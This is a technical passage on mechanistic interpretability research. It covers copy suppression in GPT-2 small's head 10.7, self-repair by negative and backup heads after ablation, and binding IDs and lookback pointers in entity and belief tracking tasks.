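A similar product, with the head's OV matrix in the middle, shows how attending to each token changes every logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten that the head suppresses most. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, the figure was 78.24%.

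Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". Suppressing these would make little sense, since they recur constantly and an earlier "the" is weak evidence of whether another should come next.

### How much of the head's effect this explains

The matrices describe an idealised head that receives one prediction and attends to one token. To find out how much of the real head's effect this covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does and measured the change in the model's predictions. They focused on the head's direct effect on the logits because removing that effect raised the model's average loss by 0.0102, compared with 0.0016 for all the indirect paths through later components.

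The copy suppression-preserving ablation restricts the head in two ways. The query-key restriction keeps the head's contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the current position, and replaces the contributions from all other source tokens with their averages. The output restriction keeps only the part of each contribution that lowers the logit of its source token. For example, when the source token is "love", the head can only write against the output direction of "love".

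The score compares this ablation with one that replaces the head's whole direct effect with its average:

effect explained = 1 − D_preserved / D_removed

Each D is an average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered predictions are from the model's normal ones. It is zero if they are identical. If removing the head changed the predictions by 0.10 and the preserving ablation changed them by 0.023, the score would be 77%.

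The actual score was 76.9%. The query-key restriction alone preserved 95.2% of the head's effect and the output restriction alone 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from restricting what the head writes. The description explained more of the effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

The same ablation does less well on other measures. It preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when the researchers ignored the sign of each change. In the first figure, improvements and errors on different tokens can cancel out, and the head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better.

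Part of the gap also arises because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If the head lowers the correct token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0005, the loss rises by 0.69, but the overall distribution hardly changes. The ablation tends to discard such cases because it keeps only strongly predicted tokens.

The test is also not very specific to copy suppression. Head 10.7 scored highest, but the restrictions also preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. Its score of 76.9% is therefore more useful for comparison with other heads than as a measure of how much of the head researchers understand.

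### The unexplained part of the query

The 95.2% for the query-key restriction is weak evidence of how the head finds its targets. The restriction selects which source tokens may contribute, but it doesn't change the head's attention weights. Any signal that led the head to the same tokens would pass the test, even one that didn't lie along those tokens' output directions.

McDougall and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They recomputed the attention weights, scoring each token in the text using only the part of the residual stream that lay along that token's output direction, and left the head's output unchanged. This preserved only 25% of the head's effect, so a query that contains only the predicted token's output direction is a poor substitute for the real one.

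The simplified head often failed to attend to proper nouns. The real head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the simplified one. To correct for this, the researchers included the output directions of closely related tokens. They also fitted a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary, using text that was not in the test. The score rose to 61%. Much of that improvement could come from the fitted numbers, which let the simplified head attend more to some kinds of token regardless of how strongly the model predicts them.

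| What the test keeps | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly predicted sources, and only the suppression of each source token | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Strongly predicted sources | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Only the suppression of each source token | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | Average size of the change in loss | 45% |
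| Attention based on output directions | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related tokens and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

Something perpendicular to the predicted token's output direction must also help the head attend to that token. On the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues broke down by component how much more the head attends to the indirect object than to the subject. The largest terms came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 on the query side and the first MLP on the key side. For both name movers, the part of the output perpendicular to the name's output direction contributed slightly more than the part along it.

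The output direction still has a causal effect, since adding more of it to the query in IOI prompts made the head attend more to the corresponding name. On ordinary text, the perpendicular part also seems to work together with the prediction. The researchers rarely found cases in which the output direction alone gave far too little attention but the perpendicular part alone gave about the right amount. Such cases would suggest that the head sometimes attends for an entirely different reason.

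The head can attend to one form of a word and suppress another more strongly, which may account for some of the perpendicular part. In 42% of cases, the token the head attended to was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" for "prisons", "wrapping" for "Wrap", or the same word with a space in front.

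The average cosine similarity between the two forms was 0.52. If their output directions are about that similar, a prediction of "prison" has 0.52 of its length along the output direction of "prisons" and 0.85 at right angles to it. A test that keeps only the direction of "prisons" would discard most of the signal, even though the head is responding to a prediction as usual. This difference between forms can't easily explain the result on IOI, where the predicted name and the name in the text are the same token.

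McDougall and colleagues do not know what the rest of the perpendicular part represents. Components that copy a token may write other information about it along with the prediction, and the head may have learned to use both, but no experiment has tested this.

The key is also more complicated than the matrix suggests. The head's average attention to the tokens that mattered most was 0.21. Keeping only the part of the key's input that lay along the token's embedding after the first MLP typically lowered attention by 0.09. Using everything the model computes from the token alone reduced the typical drop to 0.06.

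### Anti-induction and false statements

Earlier research had found anti-induction heads, which do the opposite of induction heads. Given a sequence such as "A B … A", they lower the score of "B". Copy suppression explains this more simply than assuming that the head recognises the repeated sequence. Once the induction heads have predicted "B", a copy suppression head can use that prediction alone to find the earlier "B".

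To test the connection, McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on how strongly they suppressed the repeated token in random sequences and the correct name in IOI. Among heads that scored positively on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 scored highest on both. Someone who studied only one of the tasks could easily have concluded that this head was specialized for it.

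*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studied prompts that contradict facts GPT-2 small learned in training. For example, a prompt might state that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then repeat the sentence without its last word. The model usually copies the false answer. The paper found that heads 10.7 and 11.10, which both attend mainly to the false answer in the prompt, together supply about 70% of the total contribution against it. Removing both heads cut the share of correct answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

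These heads might recognise false statements, or they might suppress whatever the model is about to copy. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, compared the two explanations by multiplying the heads' attention to the answer stated in the prompt. When that answer was false, multiplying the attention by 5 or 10 raised the share of correct answers to between 50% and 53%. When it was true, the same change lowered GPT-2 small's share of correct answers to below 90% with a factor of 5 and below 70% with a factor of 10. Heads in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, showed the same pattern.

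The heads therefore suppress true answers too, as expected from copy suppression. The experiment is weaker evidence about their queries, because the researchers set the attention strength by hand. But the heads must already attend to true answers to some degree, since multiplying zero attention would have changed nothing.

The contribution of these heads also depends on the type of answer, such as a place or a language. In GPT-2 small, the effect of the most influential heads always has the same direction, and only its strength varies. Some heads in Pythia-6.9B promote the stated falsehood for one type of answer and the fact for another. A single rule for every token may therefore describe heads in larger models less well.

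### Why a model would learn to suppress its own predictions

Most attention heads make the model's predictions more concentrated on a few tokens, but head 10.7 spreads them out. It also reduces overconfidence, the tendency to give predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. McDougall and colleagues measured this by removing each head's direct effect and comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often it was right. (Their text also says that removing head 10.7 makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts their own measurement and is probably a slip.)

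One theory is that copy suppression heads form to reduce overconfidence. Raising a predicted token's probability from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.01 if the prediction is correct. If the prediction is wrong and the increase halves the correct token's probability, the loss rises by 0.69. A head that lowers the probability of very confident predictions can therefore reduce the average loss even if most of those predictions are right.

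*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) offers some support for this theory. Small models trained to sort lists also develop copy-suppressing heads, but these work in parallel with the copying head and can't read its output, so they can't detect and correct its mistakes. Instead, they seem to make small adjustments to its effect.

Another theory is that copying develops first and suppression then corrects it. Many words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so a model could learn early to repeat them too readily. McDougall and colleagues suggested looking at models saved during training to see which behaviour came first.

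Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this for IOI in three Pythia models. Early in training, all three preferred the repeated name to the correct one. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, even though its predictions on ordinary text were steadily improving. The researchers identified a set of heads that made this error worse. When they replaced what these heads read at the repeated name's first mention with information about another name, the heads' output shifted towards that name, so the heads were copying.

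The head that later does most to suppress the repeated name in Pythia-160M was almost inactive at this stage.

| Training of Pythia-160M | Attention to the second mention of the name | Direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then copied the fully trained head's weights into the model from step 2,000 and changed nothing else. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, 35% of the improvement the model later made. The same change recovered 68% and 41% in the two larger models. Some of the information that the trained head reads through its query and key weights must therefore have been in the residual stream before the head learned to use it.

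The copying theory predicts this order of events, but the order doesn't show that copying caused suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also produce the same order, and that testing the cause would require changing how copying develops during training.

It is also unclear whether their head works like head 10.7, because they did not test what its query contains. In the trained Pythia-160M, the head gives 93.4% of its attention to the second mention of the name. Both mentions are the same token, so a head that only matched the predicted token with its copies would not favor one so strongly. Its query or key must also include something else, such as position or the fact that the second mention is a repeat.

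A third theory is that negative heads keep a model from immediately repeating the current token. When a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the current token's embedding raises that token's own logit, and a negative head could cancel this effect. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in such models. But Pythia models use separate matrices and still have negative heads, so this can't be the only reason these heads exist.

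The theories are compatible, and a head may form for one reason and later become useful for another. For example, the head could have learned to suppress exact copies first and learned to suppress related words later.

### Copy suppression in other models

The closest match to head 10.7 is in GPT-2 medium. McDougall and colleagues repeated the query-key test on all of that model's heads, and the two that stood out were among the three that most strongly opposed the correct name in IOI. For other models, the evidence is about how heads affect the output, and nobody has shown in comparable detail how those heads' queries find the token to suppress.

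McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters. In Llama-2 7B and 13B, heads 26.28 and 30.24 were the clearest examples, but each had a much weaker effect on the output than head 10.7. The researchers suggest that larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. Some of the Llama heads suppressed copies in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences, so they may also be more specialised.

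*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that copy suppression heads and name movers appear at about the same stage of training in Pythia models of different sizes. The copy suppression heads help with IOI in these models because they mainly suppress the wrong name. According to the paper, this happens because earlier layers predict both names and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often.

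When newer models write lists, they also suppress words they have already used. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They considered two ways the models could avoid repeating an answer. Earlier heads could steer later ones away from answers already given, as the inhibition heads do in IOI, or the model could first predict every suitable answer and then lower the scores of those it had used.

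The results favour the second. In the middle and later layers, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers, including those already in the list. From about layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowered their scores. When Yan and Jia blocked that attention, the late MLPs also suppressed those answers less, so the MLPs normally strengthen the suppression.

Copy suppression would produce this sequence, with prediction first and suppression afterwards. But Yan and Jia added up the heads in each layer and did not examine their queries, so the late heads could find the earlier answers either by reading the model's predictions, as head 10.7 does, or by attending to every item already in the list.

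## What name movers tell negative and backup heads

Name movers receive information through their queries, and they also supply information to heads in later layers. The name they write at END stays in the residual stream, where those heads can use it to form their own queries.

Wang and colleagues first saw signs of this when they checked whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out the three they knew, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then remeasured each remaining head's direct effect on the output. The negative heads now opposed the correct name less, and 10.7 supported it. Several heads that had contributed little before became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues picked the eight strongest that had no other role in the circuit and called them backup name movers. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

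The eight backup heads behave differently from one another before the knockout. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 act much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both names, 11.2 prefers S1, and 9.7 attends to S2. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the first two name movers and before the third, so their output cannot change when the name movers are removed. Only the other six, in layers 10 and 11, can respond through their queries.

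### Opposite responses to the same name

McDougall and colleagues found that when a name mover copies "Mary", negative heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. The two kinds of head also have opposite effects on the output, so removing the name movers shifts both towards the correct answer.

| | Attention to "Mary" when the name movers are removed | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Change in Mary's logit |
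|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Falls | Lowers her logit | Rises |
| Backup head | Rises | Raises her logit | Rises |

A name mover thus lowers a backup head's attention to the correct name, much as an inhibition head lowers a name mover's attention to an incorrect one.

McDougall and colleagues looked for these responses in the weights. For each name mover and each head in layers 10 and 11, they calculated

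M = MLP₀(W_E)ᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

W_OV belongs to the name mover and W_QK to the later head. As in the analysis of head 10.7, MLP₀(W_E) stands for what the residual stream contains about each token after the first MLP. The first two factors give what the name mover writes when it attends to a name. The last two turn that output into a query and compare it with the key of every name. Each entry of M is the score that the later head gives one name when the name mover has copied a given name, and on the diagonal the two names are the same.

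They restricted M to 141 names and ranked each diagonal entry within its column. For "Mary", this compares the score of "Mary" when the name mover copies "Mary" with its score when the name mover copies each of the other 140 names. A rank of 1 means that copying "Mary" draws the most attention to "Mary", and a rank of 141 means that it draws the least. If the copied name made no difference, the median rank would be about 71. The medians tended to be below 71 for the negative heads and above 71 for the backup heads.

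This test uses the name mover's whole output, so it does not depend on the later heads reading only the predicted name. But it leaves out the rest of the query, and a rank does not measure how much attention would shift on a real sentence.

### Cutting the connection

McDougall and colleagues also tested the connection to the negative heads on IOI prompts, by replacing the input these heads receive from the name movers with its value on prompts with three unrelated names. Head 10.7 then attended to IO only 0.08 more than to S1, and head 11.10 only 0.0006 more, so their preference for the correct name depends almost entirely on the name movers. The difference alone does not show whether the heads still attend to both names or now attend elsewhere.

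The paper measures how much of the self-repair comes from negative heads by comparing every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers. The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total increase. The paper is unclear about which heads were removed. Its text refers to all three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9. If head 10.0 was left in place, it may have done some of the repair.

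In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on the prompts tested, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response helps to preserve the answer.

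Holding them fixed removed only about half of the 1.11 they had added, so other components probably made up for some of the loss. Head 11.10 could be one of these components, since it suppresses a name less when earlier heads predict that name less strongly.

### More than the predicted name

Head 10.7 responds partly to the output direction of the predicted name and slightly more to the rest of the name movers' message. If backup heads relied mainly on the output direction, removing it from the message should largely stop them from responding.

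McDougall and colleagues tested this by changing the name movers' output and passing only part of the change into the later heads' queries, while holding the layer normalisation fixed. One version passed on the part along the correct name's output direction, and the other passed on the rest. Leaving out the output direction made little difference to most backup heads, so these heads must be responding mainly to something else in the name movers' output.

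A second experiment added increasing multiples of name mover 9.9's output to the later heads' queries. Adding only the part along the correct name's output direction was enough to make the negative heads attend more to that name. The backup heads generally attended less to the correct name when the whole output was added, but that part alone did not produce the same trend.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest that the missing part could be a signal that an earlier head has already done the task. On their account, something in the residual stream triggers name copying. The name movers respond first and write the signal, and the backup heads copy the name only if that signal is missing.

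Some evidence supports this idea. Backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when nobody has removed the name movers. They also begin copying names on IOI prompts if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But giving them this input bypasses every head and MLP in between, so the result does not show that the missing signal comes from the name movers.

Rushing and Nanda also found heads, such as head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, that reduce their own effect when their output is added to their input. A "task complete" signal would produce this effect, but so would a head that avoids tokens the model already predicts.

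The test with 141 names suggests that the message contains more than "task complete", because a signal that was the same for every name could not make a backup head avoid the copied name in particular. The part of the message outside the output direction may therefore identify the name in another way, but no experiment has isolated that part.

### A response that is always present

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout.

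They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more, and late MLPs lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple ways this can happen. Let x be an early component's contribution to the output, with a normal value of u, and let f be a later component's response. The output is

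y = x + f

In erasure, the later component outputs f = −x, so it always cancels the earlier component's output, x. In this version of self-repair, f is 0 when x has its normal value and u otherwise, so the later component becomes active only when the earlier one fails.

A partial, gradual response makes the two cases look more alike. Suppose that a negative head contributes −0.4x and a backup head contributes 0.4(u − x). With u = 3, removing the early component has the following effects:

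| | Later head, before | Later head, after | Output, before | Output, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −1.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.2 |

Each later head's contribution rises by 1.2, and the output falls by 1.8 instead of 3. The backup head follows the same rule before and after the removal, even though it seems to switch on.

A complete removal cannot distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed the name movers' signal in steps. They moved heads 9.6 and 9.9 between their values on a prompt and on a contrasting prompt, and measured what each later head contributed at each step. They fitted the results with a straight line:

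E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for the midpoint between the two prompts and −1 for the contrasting signal. A negative slope γ means the head supports the correct answer more as the name movers' signal weakens.

Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to read this signal. The responses of seven fit straight lines with negative slopes, the steepest being head 10.7's. The lines also predicted most of the results at two intermediate steps left out of the fit. This suggests a gradual response already present in the normal model rather than a backup that switches on after damage.

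The slopes also suggest that the name movers affect later heads through their queries. Across the ten heads, slope steepness had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the query composition score between the name movers and the later head. The correlations for keys and values were about −0.25. Ten heads in one model are a small sample, and some of the results for individual heads depended on including the unmodified run in the fit.

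Head 11.10 was the clearest exception, because its response was curved. Ahmad and colleagues traced the curve to head 10.7, which also reads the name movers' output and then changes what 11.10 reads. When the name movers predict "Mary" less strongly, 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less, which partly offsets the drop in what 11.10 reads. When the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost four times as steep.

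McDougall and colleagues had found the same connection in ordinary text. Up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss passed through 11.10. Once 10.7 has suppressed a predicted token, 11.10 suppresses it less, so 11.10 can also act as a backup for 10.7.

Components often oppose each other in some newer models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output during normal operation in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this layer-wide pattern cannot explain its negative heads.

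### What ablation can miss

Self-repair makes it harder to measure a query-side connection by its effect on the answer. When Wang and colleagues patched the inhibition heads' signal into the name movers' queries, the negative and backup heads could still respond. When they do, the logit difference changes less than the name movers' output does, so the connection looks weaker than it is.

Cutting a name mover's connection to either kind of later head should raise the logit for "Mary", because a negative head then suppresses the name less and a backup head copies it more. The sign of these effects can mislead, since a search that keeps only connections whose removal harms the answer would discard both. Removing a name mover completely produces both gains but also removes its direct support for "Mary", so a small total change can be the sum of several large effects that partly cancel.

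Connections into the backup heads can also be very hard to detect while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues tested whether standard importance scores could pick out the eight backup heads in the normal model. For each score, they measured the probability that it ranks a random backup head above a random other head, which is 0.5 by chance. The best score achieved a probability of 0.665. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the probability to 0.941.

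The result was specific to the name movers. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that affected the model about as much, the probability fell to about 0.40. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes the general problem that a patching result includes interactions with other components, which can make a component seem less or more important than it is.

Some self-repair does not involve queries. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, and layer normalisation amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair across several models by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the direct effect lost. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. On the tokens where each head mattered most, normalisation alone made up for roughly 30% of its direct effect. This is a rough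 average, since self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Fixing the normalisation removes this effect. When Gong and colleagues fixed it, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so the effect explains little of the heads' response.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by measuring the receiving head's attention, as McDougall and colleagues did for the negative heads, or by holding all later heads at their normal outputs. The second method isolates the direct effect but does not show how the whole model would behave.

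The choice of replacement also matters. Ahmad and colleagues calculated where mean ablation falls on their λ scale. On average it falls near 0 for both 9.6 and 9.9, as one would hope. But it falls outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs for 9.9 and 40% for 9.6. On those pairs, the ablation pushes the name mover's signal beyond its value on either prompt, and the later heads respond to this overshoot as well.

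## Position pointers in entity tracking and belief tracking

In IOI, the position signal only has to separate two names. Larger models can retrieve an item from a longer list, as in "The apple is in Box F, the coin is in Box Q, the map is in Box X. Box F contains the", which should continue with "apple". A head at the final "the" can copy the answer by attending to "apple", but only if its query matches something in the key there. That key can reflect that "apple" is the first object in the list, but not that its box is labeled "F", because the label comes later. The model therefore needs a way to turn "Box F" into something like "first object" and put that into the query.

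### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied what a model stores while it reads such a list. They told LLaMA-30B that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They hypothesized that the model attaches the same tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. "Alice" and "France" would get tag 0, and "Bob" and "Thailand" tag 1. When asked about Bob, the model would then retrieve the country with tag 1.

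If the tags are vectors that the model simply adds, the activation at a country's token is

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) the tag. Subtracting the average activation at the first country from the average at the second cancels the countries and leaves the difference between the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. They then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should exchange the tags and leave the countries alone.

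Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for questions about the second, so the model nearly always chose the other person's city. Exchanging the names' tags had the same effect. Exchanging both sets of tags brought accuracy back to at least 97%, because the pairs matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Tags estimated from one kind of sentence can also work on another. On a task with three people and three countries, tags estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags from the countries task itself and about 30% for random ones. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task that the model solves in a different way.

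They also altered the position encodings so that the two names, or the two countries, appeared to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the model doesn't find the country by its location in the text. The tag could still record the order of the pairs, since the model had already written it before the swap. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) supports this reading. It found a low-dimensional subspace that mainly encodes order, and changing activations there changed which items the model treated as a pair. Later work calls these tags ordering IDs.

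All these experiments edit what the model stores in the context, so they don't show how a question gets the right tag or which heads compare it with the stored tags. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some attention heads make this comparison.

### The entity-tracking circuit

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the heads that perform this task in Llama-7B. Their prompts list seven boxes labeled with random letters, and the model names the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. They worked backward from the output with path patching on 300 prompts, replacing activations with those from prompts with random objects, labels and questions. They found 90 heads this way and pruned them to 72, in four groups. For the apple example, the groups work as follows.

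| Heads | Number | Where they write | Where they attend | What their output mainly carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | First "F" | The clause about Box F | Unknown |
| Position detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | First "F" | Position of the object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Final "the" | "F" in the question | Position of the object |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Final "the" | "apple" | The object itself |

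The information passes through values until it reaches the final token. There, the position transmitters' output enters the value fetchers' queries and directs them to "apple". In the IOI circuit, the inhibition heads connect to the name movers in the same way.

To find out what each group carries, Prakash and colleagues patched in its output from a second prompt with different objects and labels. Suppose the original prompt asks about its first box and the second prompt asks about its third. If the heads carry the object, the model should name the object from the second prompt. If they carry position, it should name the third object in the original prompt, which is not the right answer to either prompt. They tested for the box's label in a similar way. They trained a mask to select the heads in each group that best produced each result. The mask selected 14 of the 20 position detectors and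 5 of the 7 position transmitters for position, and all 40 value fetchers for the object.

The 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy of 66% when every other attention head was mean-ablated and all MLPs were left intact. Random sets of the same size scored close to zero. The circuit is still incomplete. Removing the value fetchers reduced accuracy to 0% in the isolated circuit but to 19% in the full model, so other heads, perhaps backups, must also be able to fetch the object.

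The meaning of "position" here is less certain. Prakash and colleagues patched in the transmitters' output from prompts they had altered in various ways, then checked whether the model named the object they expected. It did so 34% to 38% of the time when the altered prompt had filler text at either end or extra words between the object and its box. The rate was 31% with an extra box at the end of the list, and 25% with an extra box at the start when the expected answer didn't count that box. Changing "is in" to "is not in" for the queried box lowered the rate to 18%, barely above chance.

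They suggest that the model counts the object-box pairs from the start and also tracks how each object relates to its box, though the low figures make this tentative. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a list.

The quality of the position information seems to limit the model's accuracy. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic reach 82% accuracy on the same task using largely the same circuit. Copying the transmitters' outputs from either version into the original model raised its accuracy. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised it to the fine-tuned models' level, though these outputs also reflect any improvement in the queries.

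### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a general form of this process, which they call a lookback:

1. The model forms a reference at an early token, such as "first character". This is the source reference.
2. Attention heads copy it to a token that holds information the model may need later. The copy there is the address, and the information beside it is the payload.
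3. Heads copy the same reference to a later token, where it serves as a pointer.
4. At the later token, a head's query matrix turns the pointer into a query that matches the key made from the address. The head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload.

If p is the pointer and a is the address, the match adds pᵀ W_QK a to the attention score. The two vectors can differ, as long as pairs from the same reference score higher than pairs from different references.

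Prakash and colleagues distinguish lookbacks from induction heads, which can look similar, by what the model copies and where. For an induction head, the model copies a word's identity only to the token after it, because the repeated word can form the matching query itself. In a lookback, the model copies the reference to both the earlier token and the later token that attends to it, so the later token can be a colon that has nothing in common with the word it retrieves.

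This scheme is useful because the model processes a story before the question about it. The model can store each piece of information under a reference and select the relevant piece once the question arrives.

### One story through the lookbacks

To test this, Prakash and colleagues built CausalToM, a dataset of short stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must answer questions such as what Bob believes the bottle contains. If asked what Bob believes the cup contains, it should answer "unknown".

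Of the 15 models they tried, only three exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without sentences about who can see whom.

| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

The main experiments used the 70-billion-parameter model and 80 pairs of stories for each test. Two lookbacks produce the answer to the question about Bob and the bottle.

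| Layers | Token | What the residual stream holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | Source references: first character, first object |
| 33–38 | "beer" | Address: first character and first object. Payload: first drink |
| By 34 | Final colon | Pointer: first character and first object |
| 34–52 | Final colon | New pointer: first drink |
| After 56 | Final colon | Payload: "beer" |

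The binding lookback comes first and fetches only the reference "first drink". Then, between layers 52 and 56, the answer lookback uses this reference as a pointer to fetch the word "beer".

The best evidence for the second pointer comes from a patch that produces an answer correct for neither story. In one example, the original story's answer is "coffee", its second drink. The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, and its answer is "tea", its first drink. Patching the final colon's residual stream from the second story into the original between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the output to "beer", the original story's first drink. If the colon had already held the drink itself at those layers, the patch would have produced "tea", as it did in all 80 cases after layer 56.

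To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of a story's two sentences and patched the residual stream at each drink into the original story. The words stayed the same, but each drink now had the other's references. In layers 33 to 38, this switched the answer to the other drink. Patching the references at the characters and containers also switched it, but only when the researchers held the residual streams at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the addresses and the pointer changed together and still matched, much as exchanging both sets of tags restored the right answer in the capitals task.

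If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, the correct answer about what Bob believes is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model forms a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. The payload seems to be a reference to Carla as the second character, which would let the binding lookback find the drink she put in the cup.

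Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from a story in which the queried character can see the other. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. They explain this gap by saying that each patch alone changes only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer match. But the gap could also arise without a pointer, if several heads moved the information over those layers and each patch replaced only part of it.

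The payload is also uncertain. Blocking attention from the second visibility sentence to the sentences before it made the patches less effective, which is consistent with the payload being a reference to Carla. But the experiment used only two characters, so it can't establish exactly what the model retrieves.

The other two models gave similar results on the same tests. In BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, the 70-billion-parameter model held the answer pointer in almost the same layers, 33 to 51, but in a quite different subspace. In stories with three characters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still used the binding and answer lookbacks. Prakash and colleagues could not test the visibility lookback with three characters because none of the three models reliably solved those stories.

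### Pointing to an item and ruling one out

A pointer and an inhibition message both work through a later head's query, and both can identify an item by its place in the text. The main difference is that a pointer raises the score of the item to fetch, while an inhibition message lowers the score of the item to avoid. On BABA prompts, however, inhibition head 8.6 works partly by raising the correct name's score.

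When there are only two candidates, ruling one out is enough to identify the other. If seven boxes start with equal scores, lowering one score by 2 leaves each of the other six with 16% of the attention, while raising one score by 2 gives that box 55%. A single inhibition message therefore suits a task in which only one name is wrong, but is a poor way to retrieve one object from a long list.

### Which heads read the pointer

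The lookback experiments patch the residual stream at particular tokens, either the whole vector or a subspace chosen for its effect on the output. A subspace chosen this way can mislead, as the illusory direction in GPT-2 small did. But patching the whole vector gave the same results in the same layers, so the evidence for the lookbacks doesn't depend on the subspaces.

To connect the answer pointer to particular heads, Prakash and colleagues multiplied each head's normalised query weights by the directions of the pointer's subspace and measured the size of the result. Heads in the later layers read most strongly from this subspace. Like a composition score, this measure shows which heads could use the pointer, but the researchers did not patch those heads' queries or keys. They did not report this measure for the binding and visibility lookbacks.

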